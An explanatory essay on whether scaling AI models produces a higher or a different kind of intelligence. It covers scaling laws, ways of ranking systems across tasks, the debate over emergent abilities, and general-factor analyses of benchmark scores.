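# Does scaling AI produce a different kind of intelligence or a higher one?

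## What "higher" and "different" mean

Scaling an artificial intelligence (AI) model means increasing its number of parameters, or the data or computing power used to train it. Scaling has driven much of the progress in AI since about 2020. Some researchers hold that larger systems rank higher on a scale of intelligence that also includes people. Others hold that these systems are developing a different kind of capability, so it makes little sense to call them more or less intelligent than a person. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about the words "higher" and "different", which people use in several senses, often without noticing.

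### Training and scaling a language model

The best-known products of scaling are language models, programs that produce text. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Developers start with random parameters and feed the network a passage of text with the continuation hidden. The network gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A loss function turns the probability of the real next token into an error, and an algorithm adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) explains that people don't need to supply the right answers for this loop, because the text already contains them. Developers then measure the error on text they kept out of training, so that memorised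 passages don't lower it.

Scaling can increase the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations. Compute depends on the other two. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) count about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

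More recently, developers have found two more ways to use computing power. The first is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour according to rewards. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, a checker marks the answer, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. The second is to let a finished model run for longer, so that it writes out more intermediate work before it answers. When OpenAI released its model o1 in 2024, it plotted accuracy on a competition for strong school mathematicians against the computing power used in each way. Accuracy rose steadily in both plots, which showed computing power on a logarithmic scale. Running a model for longer doesn't change its parameters, so "scaling" here refers only to training, and running time is named separately.

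Kaplan and colleagues wanted to know how error depends on scale. They trained networks with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that the error fell along a power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.05$$

Here $L$ is the error, $C$ is the training compute, split optimally between a larger model and more text, and $C_c$ is a constant fitted to the data. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Because the exponent is small, halving the error takes far more compute. Compute has to grow by a factor $k$ for which $k^{0.05} = 2$, so $k = 2^{20}$, or about a million. The same calculation gives a factor of about 9,000 for parameters alone (exponent 0.076) and about 1,500 for data alone (exponent 0.095).

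Halving the error is still a substantial improvement. The error is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Halving it from 4 to 2 raises the typical probability from about 2 percent to about 14 percent.

The law also holds only over a limited range. Text is partly unpredictable, so the error cannot fall to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor to the formula and treats it as a local empirical model, whose slope can differ from one regime to another. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own fit to fail at or before 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The million-fold figure describes the compute needed for improvement in the range they measured and is not a sound forecast for current models.

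What the law predicts, in any case, is error on text. It gives no list of the abilities that a model will have at a given error. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak claim, that error falls as a power of compute, from a strong claim, that new cognitive abilities appear as the error falls. Anyone can check the weak claim against a curve. The strong one, they argue, does not specify which abilities will come or when, and so no result could refute it. A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two claims can be. Suppose that one token in ten thousand of the test text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model brings the error on those tokens down from 5 to 0.1. The model can now add, and the average error has fallen by about 0.0005. Kaplan and colleagues allowed for this themselves. Smooth gains in the average may hide qualitative changes, they wrote, much as the smooth growth of an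 economy gives no indication of the particular technologies behind it. (Researchers call abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones emergent.)

### Ranking systems on a list of tasks

From here on, one system is "higher" than another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Decision theorists call this dominance. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) say that one action dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. The same comparison works for machines if we replace actions with systems and states with tasks. The scores below are invented and are out of 100. The last three columns give weighted averages.

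| System | Translation | Arithmetic | Spatial puzzles | Equal weights | Half the weight on puzzles | Four-fifths on puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 40 | 63.3 | 57.5 | 47.0 |
| C | 95 | 90 | 10 | 65.0 | 51.3 | 26.5 |

B is higher than A because it does better on translation and arithmetic and equally well on puzzles, so no choice of weights puts A ahead. C is neither higher nor lower than either, and its rank depends on the weights. It comes first with equal weights, second with half the weight on puzzles, and last with four-fifths on puzzles.

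Weighting also requires points to be comparable across tests. Calling B higher than A only requires knowing which did better on each task. Saying that C beats B requires weighing C's leads of 15 points in translation and 20 in arithmetic against B's lead of 30 in spatial puzzles, as if a point meant the same thing on all three tests. Averaging is also not the only possible rule. Dominitz and Manski describe two others from decision theory. Maximin judges an option by its worst result, and minimax regret judges it by its largest shortfall from the best result available. Maximin ties A and B at 40 and puts C behind them at 10. Minimax regret puts B first (its largest shortfall is 20 points), then C (30), then A (40). They point out that none of these rules counts as more intelligent than the others in decision theory.

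The list of tasks matters as much as the weights. If B is higher than A and we add a task on which A beats B, B is no longer higher. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that if the list contains every environment a computer could simulate, no agent is higher than any other. Two agents that behave differently must at some point take different actions after the same history. One environment can then give full reward forever after the first agent's action and none after any other, and a second environment can reverse those rewards. So "higher" has meaning only relative to a list of tasks, and whoever chooses the list needs a reason for including them.

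### A score over all environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the opposite course and weighted everything. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, where an environment is anything that takes in actions and gives back observations and a reward. A chess game fits this description, and so does a bet on the toss of two coins. Their measure is

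$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent is $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward it can expect in environment $\mu$, which never exceeds 1. $E$ is the set of all computable environments with this limit on reward, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The result is a single number, so all agents can be ranked in one order, including pairs like B and C.

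Legg and Hutter had to choose weights, because no uniform weighting exists over infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. They illustrate the effect with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It does extremely well in one complex environment, which carries little weight, and badly elsewhere, so its universal intelligence is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, a ranking that seems right but results from the choice of weights.

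Later criticism showed how much an agent's score depends on the weights given to different environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Dominitz and Manski know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. Leike and Hutter criticised the use of the shortest program, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, so the measure needs a reference machine. They describe an environment that gives zero reward forever after the first action that AIXI, Hutter's theoretically ideal agent, would take, and full reward after any other first action. A suitably odd reference machine puts nearly all the weight on this environment, so AIXI scores close to zero. With a similar construction,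 an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

In practice, no program can compute $K$ exactly, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, and rewards are hard to compare between people and machines. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) illustrates the second problem with games. The profits of two stock traders are comparable, but in a puzzle game an AI agent probably aims only at the score, while a person has internal rewards that are difficult to quantify. Choosing a set of weights gives a complete ranking of people and machines, but anyone who dislikes the ranking can dispute the weights.

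### Three senses of "different"

A large model may differ from smaller models by doing things they could not do at all. It may differ from people by being far better at some tasks and worse at others that people find no harder. Researchers call this profile of abilities jagged. It may also differ from people in how or why it reaches its results. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes this point when he compares language models with animals.

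Animals can navigate equally well by different methods. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes desert ants, which cross featureless ground and find their way back using the distances and directions they have travelled. In more complex terrain, other animals rely on landmarks. If the only test is whether the animal gets home, both methods may get a perfect score. Putting the ant in a forest would reveal the difference, because its method would work very badly there.

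A system can be both higher and different. Suppose a person scores 70 on translation, 60 on arithmetic and 85 on spatial puzzles in the table above. Model A scores lower than this person on all three tasks. Model B scores higher on translation and arithmetic but 45 points lower on puzzles, so the gains that make it higher than A also give it a different profile from the person's. A successor that scored 90, 85 and 90 would be higher than the person but might still use methods that no person uses.

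The claim that scaling yields a different intelligence *rather than* a higher one needs its own evidence. A model that fails at something people find easy has a different profile of abilities from theirs, but it may still be more intelligent than its predecessors, and further scaling may remove the failure. A model whose mechanism is unlike a person's may even be more intelligent than people. Supporting the claim requires showing that larger models improve on some tasks while they stall or get worse on others, and that this pattern continues as they grow.

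### One quantity or many

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has stated the view that there is a single scale about as plainly as anyone. He wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Those resources are chiefly training compute, data and the compute used to run the model. Every tenfold increase in resources would then add the same amount of intelligence. The claim somewhat resembles the scaling law. With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, and over a few such increases the curve is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

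But the scaling law describes error on text, while Altman's sentence is about intelligence, for which he gives no unit. Applying the law to intelligence assumes that falling error and growing intelligence are the same thing. In the same essay, Altman also expects a software-engineering agent that will be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others". This need not contradict the log claim, since an average can rise steadily while its parts rise unevenly, but the average then leaves out much of what a user would want to know.

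Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects this picture. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human cognitive mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals. In a 2021 paper, which Oldenburg and colleagues discuss, she warned against treating success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. She cited the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

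Oldenburg and colleagues call the two camps realists and pluralists. Realists think intelligence is one capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think it is many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent in a particular setting, with no common measure. Both accept the scaling curves, but realists take steady gains across many tasks as a sign of convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists take them as a sign that developers have optimised for their own benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which they score their systems. More such curves will not settle the disagreement. Evidence on whether scores on many tests rise and fall together, which is what psychologists mean by a general factor, is more directly relevant.

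Both positions have difficulties. Realists who want a ranking need weights, which raise the problems described above. Strict pluralists, as Oldenburg and colleagues concede, use the word "intelligence" in a way that distinguishes little, since if every strategy that suits its setting counts as intelligent, so does every species that has survived. They would also have to reject the comparison of A with B, on the ground that two systems never face quite the same task. That objection is hard to accept for two language models of similar design that translate the same sentences, but it is more serious when one of the two systems is a person. Positions in between are possible. For example, a researcher may believe in one underlying process while testing one domain at a time.

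In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a system might greatly surpass people. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees. Faster chips can make the same model answer sooner, and more chips can run more copies of it. A company could therefore achieve far more with its systems without any copy getting better at thinking. Whether this counts as higher intelligence depends again on which tasks are on the list, and in particular on whether they have deadlines.

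Three questions apply to each of the cases that follow:

- What changes with scale: the score, the range of tasks, or the kind of mistake?
- Does the gap between the systems and people widen or close, and is it a gap in ability, in mechanism or in motive?
- Is scale the cause, or is it the training objective or the hardware?

What caused an improvement is usually the hardest question to answer, because developers seldom change one thing at a time. Kaplan and colleagues could attribute improvements to scale because they kept the objective and the type of text fixed and varied model size, data and compute separately. Successive commercial models tend to differ in size, data, reinforcement learning and running time at once, so a newer model's better score does not show which change produced it.

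## Abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow

In GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI presented in 2020, the model with 6 billion parameters got about 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) takes these figures from a 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues. The models differed in size but were trained on the same amount of text. Their error in predicting ordinary text fell smoothly over the same range, as the scaling laws predict. The jump in addition looks like a clear case of scale producing something different, because the largest model could do what the smaller ones mostly could not.

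### The 2022 definition

The definition of emergent abilities given earlier, as those that only larger models have, comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Performance typically stays near the level of guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it, so extending the flat part of the curve would not predict the climb. Much of the paper's evidence comes from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model's parameters don't change. The paper shows eight such curves from five model families. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

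Scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead researchers about what larger models will do. One example is Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but 540 billion parameters, later beat guessing, so the obstacle was GPT-3's size.

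Some techniques also work only in models above a certain size. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, known as chain-of-thought prompting, beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow written instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved it at 68 billion. However, another group soon got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design, and Wei and colleagues did not treat any threshold as fixed. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and Gopher, with 280 billion, both did well on the MMLU benchmark and used similar amounts of training compute.

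### An all-or-nothing score

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo blamed the scoring. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and the digits are independent, it gets an answer of $L$ digits right with probability

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

For a five-digit answer this gives:

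| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Accuracy per digit rises by 30 points and then by 15, while the all-or-nothing score rises by about 30 points and then by about 45. The all-or-nothing score therefore improves faster even as improvement in the underlying skill slows.

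The same formula makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look much less sudden. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 percent accuracy per digit. Per-digit accuracy then rises by about 19 points with each doubling of the model's size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling between 13 and 175 billion. The digits are not actually independent, because a missed carry makes the next digit wrong, and Schaeffer and colleagues use the assumption only as an approximation. Still, the formula is also consistent with Wei and colleagues' report of three-digit addition appearing at 13 billion parameters and four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion, since it treats each extra digit as another chance to fail.

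Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from how performance is measured. When they scored the same answers by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved steadily with model size instead of rising sharply. They also tested the models on more problems, because a hundred problems are too few to reliably detect an accuracy of one in a thousand. On the larger test, even the smallest models did better than chance.

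Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can make gradual progress look like emergence, but they thought this explanation was incomplete because multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers, also produce jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice grading has a threshold too, since a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most probable wrong one 0.32 scores zero, while a slightly larger model that gives them 0.34 and 0.30 gets full marks. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under multiple-choice grading or exact matching. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far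 the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

Berti and colleagues are unconvinced by the scoring argument. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724, it has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, so the number of edits needed to correct an answer may be a poor measure of skill at arithmetic. They also object that one of the smooth curves has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from 10 to nearly 100 percent look modest. That rise matters to anyone who needs correct sums, whatever its cause. The scoring argument does establish a narrower point, that a sudden rise in a score is not evidence of a sudden change in the model.

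### Jumps that survive partial credit

Scores on some tasks jump even when partly correct answers earn credit. Berti and colleagues list four such tasks from the earlier literature: an arithmetic task, questions about the chemical elements, translation from French into English, and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because BLEU, the usual translation score, rewards runs of several matching words and so is not proportional to the number of correct words either. Wei and colleagues also found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability models gave to the right answers was already rising while their scores, including BLEU, stayed flat.

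*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this more directly by training models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and measuring their performance repeatedly during training. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, performance stayed flat until the error on training text fell below a certain level, and then rose. This happened whether performance was measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score. Models of different sizes with the same error performed about equally well. The paper therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher error lack it and models with lower error have it, a definition discussed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). By this definition, size matters because it lowers the error, and a smaller model can reach the same level by training for longer.

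According to Berti and colleagues, however, Sun and Wang compared 1,186 publicly available models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and none of the benchmarks showed the sharp transition of the 2022 definition. Scores varied with size in uneven curves. Pooling so many models could hide real jumps, though. If each model family improves suddenly but at a different size, the average will rise gradually.

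### Runs that differ only in their random start

The same training setup can produce different results depending on a number called the seed, which sets a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. Large models are expensive to train, so scaling curves usually show one run at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained hundreds of small models with the same data and settings but different seeds.

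One of their tasks was addition. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the last digit of the answer first, and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The researchers trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes, the models split into one group that coped with the longer numbers and another that mostly failed, with few in between. As model size increased, the share of models scoring above 20 percent rose gradually, and so did the average score of those models. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size.

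A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose successful runs score 90 and failed runs score 5, and the chance of success at four successive model sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The average score over many runs rises in a straight line, from 22 to 39, 56 and 73. But the most likely score for a single run is 5 at the first two sizes and 90 at the last two. Anyone who trains one model per size will probably see a jump, and where it appears will depend partly on luck. On a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues found that scores jumped with size for one seed and rose almost in a straight line for another.

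The gradual rise in the odds of success starts abruptly. No run succeeded at addition until the models had three layers, in the series that varied depth, or two attention heads per layer, in the series that varied width. Zhao and colleagues take this as the minimum capacity the task needs. Models had to be much larger before most runs succeeded, so the jump in an ordinary scaling curve can greatly overstate how large a model must be to succeed at all.

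To test existing language models, the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 percent MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10 percent, some runs scored near zero and others scored higher. With more than 20 percent, all of them reached at least roughly the level of guessing. A model three times as large reached that level consistently with the 10 percent mixture. More relevant data therefore had much the same effect as more parameters. However, the runs differed largely in whether the model had relearned to give a valid multiple-choice answer at all, which is a modest ability, and they shared most of their original parameters.

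The two groups do not come from the scoring rule alone. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching on the additions with the model's error on its worst digit, a continuous quantity, and the runs still formed two clusters. The MMLU runs also stayed split when measured by the probability of the right answer, whereas error on ordinary training text formed a single smooth hump. (They also write that 8 percent of the most sharply rising BIG-Bench tasks remain emergent according to Schaeffer and colleagues. That figure seems to be what is left after the 92 percent above, and it shows only that some jumps appeared under other scores.)

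### Learning where to look

If one training run learns an ability and another doesn't, some part of the two networks ought to differ. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in attention. At each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then passes on a mixture of their information in proportion to the weights. The weights therefore determine which parts of the text can influence the next prediction.

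The experiments used Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. The simple tasks were to repeat a string, complete a word that occurred earlier, continue a numbered list, and work out who receives something. In the last task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then has John give something away, and the model should continue with "Mary".

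Some of the smallest models never succeeded at the copying task, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. In each run, the probability of the right token stayed low for a long time and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring objection does not apply. However, the saved copies are up to 1,000 training steps apart, so a jump that looks sudden could have taken that long. The researchers tested single examples, and models learned different examples of the same task at different times, so an average over many examples would rise less steeply.

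Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from the first copy that could do the task and inserted them into the copy before it, leaving every other parameter unchanged. Inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the missing performance. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token that needed copying, and the model needed both. Because they chose the heads for their effect on the answer, some improvement was bound to follow, but the size of the recovery means that the earlier copy already had most of what it needed except the right attention patterns.

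Their experiments with artificial data suggest why a pattern of attention can appear suddenly. A small model was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each of which showed whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. Finding two of the three positions doesn't help a head predict the answer, because the third bit can still make the total odd or even with equal probability. Training therefore has little partial success to build on. Error stayed flat for long stretches between sudden drops, and the researchers traced one drop to two heads jointly finding the inputs for one output bit. When they pushed the heads towards the right positions, the model learned almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant bits, models made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but with the push they finished in fewer than 1,000.

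Adding attention heads lowered the error, perhaps because each head searches separately, so more heads make it more likely that one will find the pattern. Adding layers to the model for the 16-bit task made it worse, and versions with 8 or 12 layers failed despite having more parameters. A different design, MLP-Mixer, which learns a fixed way of mixing positions, learned this task about ten times faster than the standard design but did worse on another. So scale raises the odds of finding a pattern, and so can a design that suits the task. It is uncertain how far this explains GPT-3's arithmetic because, as the researchers acknowledge, the language models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were elementary.

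Large models may also be better at keeping what they find. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks on mixtures of common and rare tasks. In their simplified theory, a network keeps the features (useful directions in the data) with the highest utility, which is how often a task occurs multiplied by how much the feature helps with it. Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and a rare one makes up 5 percent, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features then have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore keeps only those for the common task, while one with room for five also keeps the rare task's best feature.

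In the experiments, small networks learned a little of the rare task whenever it appeared and then lost it as training on common tasks resumed, while wide networks retained what they had learned and built on it. Huang and colleagues then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in at chosen frequencies, and only the larger ones learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Small networks could represent every task in the artificial mixtures, but they failed to learn some because training on other tasks displaced them. A small network's failure to learn a task therefore doesn't mean that it could never represent it.

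### A stricter test for emergence

The word "emergence" has an older meaning in physics. In a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that one cannot understand a large collection of particles by extrapolating from a few. "At each level of complexity entirely new properties appear," he wrote, and they need laws of their own. For example, each water molecule has a position and a momentum, but an engineer can predict the flow of water in a pipe from pressure and density without following any of the molecules.

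*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that claims of emergence in language models should require evidence of a new internal organisation, one that allows a shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour without the microscopic details. The paper lists five signs of emergence, of which at least some should hold: reorganisation as components are added, a phase transition, compressed internal representations that the system uses, a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities, and the transfer of abilities to different tasks. A surprising score is not one of these signs, because a system can improve suddenly without emergence, as when a computer program does nothing useful until someone adds its last loop.

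Krakauer and colleagues are especially cautious about systems that learn. Magnets and fluids produce complex behaviour from simple parts, which they call "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models take in much of their structure from their surroundings, which they call "knowledge-in". Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually to fit human text, so it may simply have programmed a new ability into the model from that text. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell whether this is the case.

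Baherwani and colleagues looked inside the model, and their result can be judged by two of the three questions that Berti and colleagues supply. The first is whether a simple mechanism tracks the ability. One does for these tasks, since readable attention patterns form at about the moment the model starts to succeed. The other is whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour. It does in one direction, since inserting the patterns makes the ability appear earlier.

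The result does not establish that we can ignore the individual weights. The patterns show where information comes from, but the rest of the network still determines what information moves and what happens to it. The effect was spread over many heads, and when the researchers compared different examples of the copying task in the largest models, the sets of important heads overlapped by only 23 percent on average (random sets would have overlapped by about 5 percent). A rule like "find the last time this token occurred and predict what followed it" is a good start on a compressed description because it applies to any token, but this work does not show that such rules predict the model's behaviour in general. The artificial 16-bit task comes closer because a short list of positions captures nearly everything the model must learn, but the researchers built that list into the data. By Krakauer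 and colleagues' standard, the finding is good partial evidence for an emergent capability.

In their view, gaining new abilities is no evidence of what they call emergent intelligence. A pocket calculator has many capabilities but no intelligence, they argue, because it cannot notice that two of its methods are alike or adapt one of them to a new problem. They define intelligence as using a few compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems, quickly and with little energy. For example, people carried the inverse-square law by analogy from gravity to electricity and sound. They also cite experiments in which people and monkeys learned associations between symbols. Both could learn them through laborious trial and error, but people could learn them in minutes from a spoken explanation.

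This definition makes efficiency part of intelligence. Under it, a system that used brute force to solve every problem a person can, and many more, would be more capable but not more intelligent. The comparison of scores used here would still rank it as a higher intelligence. Someone who accepts the definition can therefore agree with every measurement above and still deny that scaling has produced more intelligence, so that part of the dispute depends on what one values in a solution.

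### Different from a small model, or different from people

A new mechanism makes a large model different from a small one. Whether it also makes the large model different from people depends on what the mechanism does, and in these cases it mostly brings the model closer to what people can do. People can add three-digit numbers, repeat strings, continue lists and work out from a sentence who received a present. A model that gains these abilities without losing others has a higher intelligence than its predecessor, and its abilities are more like a person's.

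In Zhao and colleagues' experiment on English grammar, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main one, as English speakers do. The first rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". Models with three layers followed neither rule consistently and scored about 70 percent. With six layers, most runs scored 100 percent and some scored zero. The larger models followed a rule more consistently, but their random starting point determined whether it was the English rule or the other one.

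It is still unknown whether the larger models also work as people do. An attention head that finds the earlier occurrence of a token may or may not resemble something in human memory, and none of these experiments compared the two. Jumps in scores between successive models can't show whether they work like people, because no people were tested for comparison.

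## People and models on the same tests

The experiments on emergence compared models with other models. Comparing models with people requires many tests that both have taken and a way to combine the results. Psychologists developed a way to do this long before language models existed, and most attempts to rank AI systems on one scale use it.

### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He attributed this to a single ability, general intelligence, which he called *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores. (David Krakauer also co-wrote the paper on emergence discussed above.)

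Percentages of this kind come from principal component analysis. Suppose many people take three tests. The analyst first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 3. The analysis then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component. The second is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component weights the tests equally and has a variance of $1 + 2r$. For $k$ tests, its share of the total is

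$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

| Correlation between each pair | Share with three tests | Share with ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 82% |

When three tests correlate with one another at 0.8, one dimension accounts for 87 percent of the variation in scores, and at 0.4 it still accounts for 60 percent. The share also depends on the number of tests, so percentages from a short set of tests and a long one are not directly comparable.

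A large first component means that scores rise and fall together, but it doesn't explain why. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson argued that overlap between tests could produce this pattern without any general ability. Suppose the mind has many small, independent abilities, each test uses 100 of them, and any two tests share 50. Scores on any two tests then correlate at about 0.5, and with ten tests the first component accounts for 55 percent of the variation, which is as much as psychologists find in people.

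### One dimension among models

The same analysis can be done with AI models instead of people. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac applied it to 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variation. They called it general achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. They found little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

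*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation in scores. The research organisation Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks, and the first component captured about half the variation. This figure may be lower partly because Epoch AI used more benchmarks.

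In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (These two figures also appear reversed in the write-up, but only this order fits its conclusion.) A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics.

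Some of this agreement comes from pooling old and new models. Suppose one model from 2020 scores 20 on the first test and 30 on the second, while another scores 30 and 20. Two models from 2025 score 80 and 90, and 90 and 80. In each year, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other. Yet the correlation across all four models is 0.95, because the new models beat the old ones on both tests. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years will tend to show high correlations for this reason.

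Krakauer estimated the size of the effect using 19 models' scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). One dimension accounted for 90 percent of the variation. He then fitted a straight line of score against release date for each benchmark and analysed only how far each score was above or below the line. The share dropped to 77 percent, so models that scored well for their date on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others.

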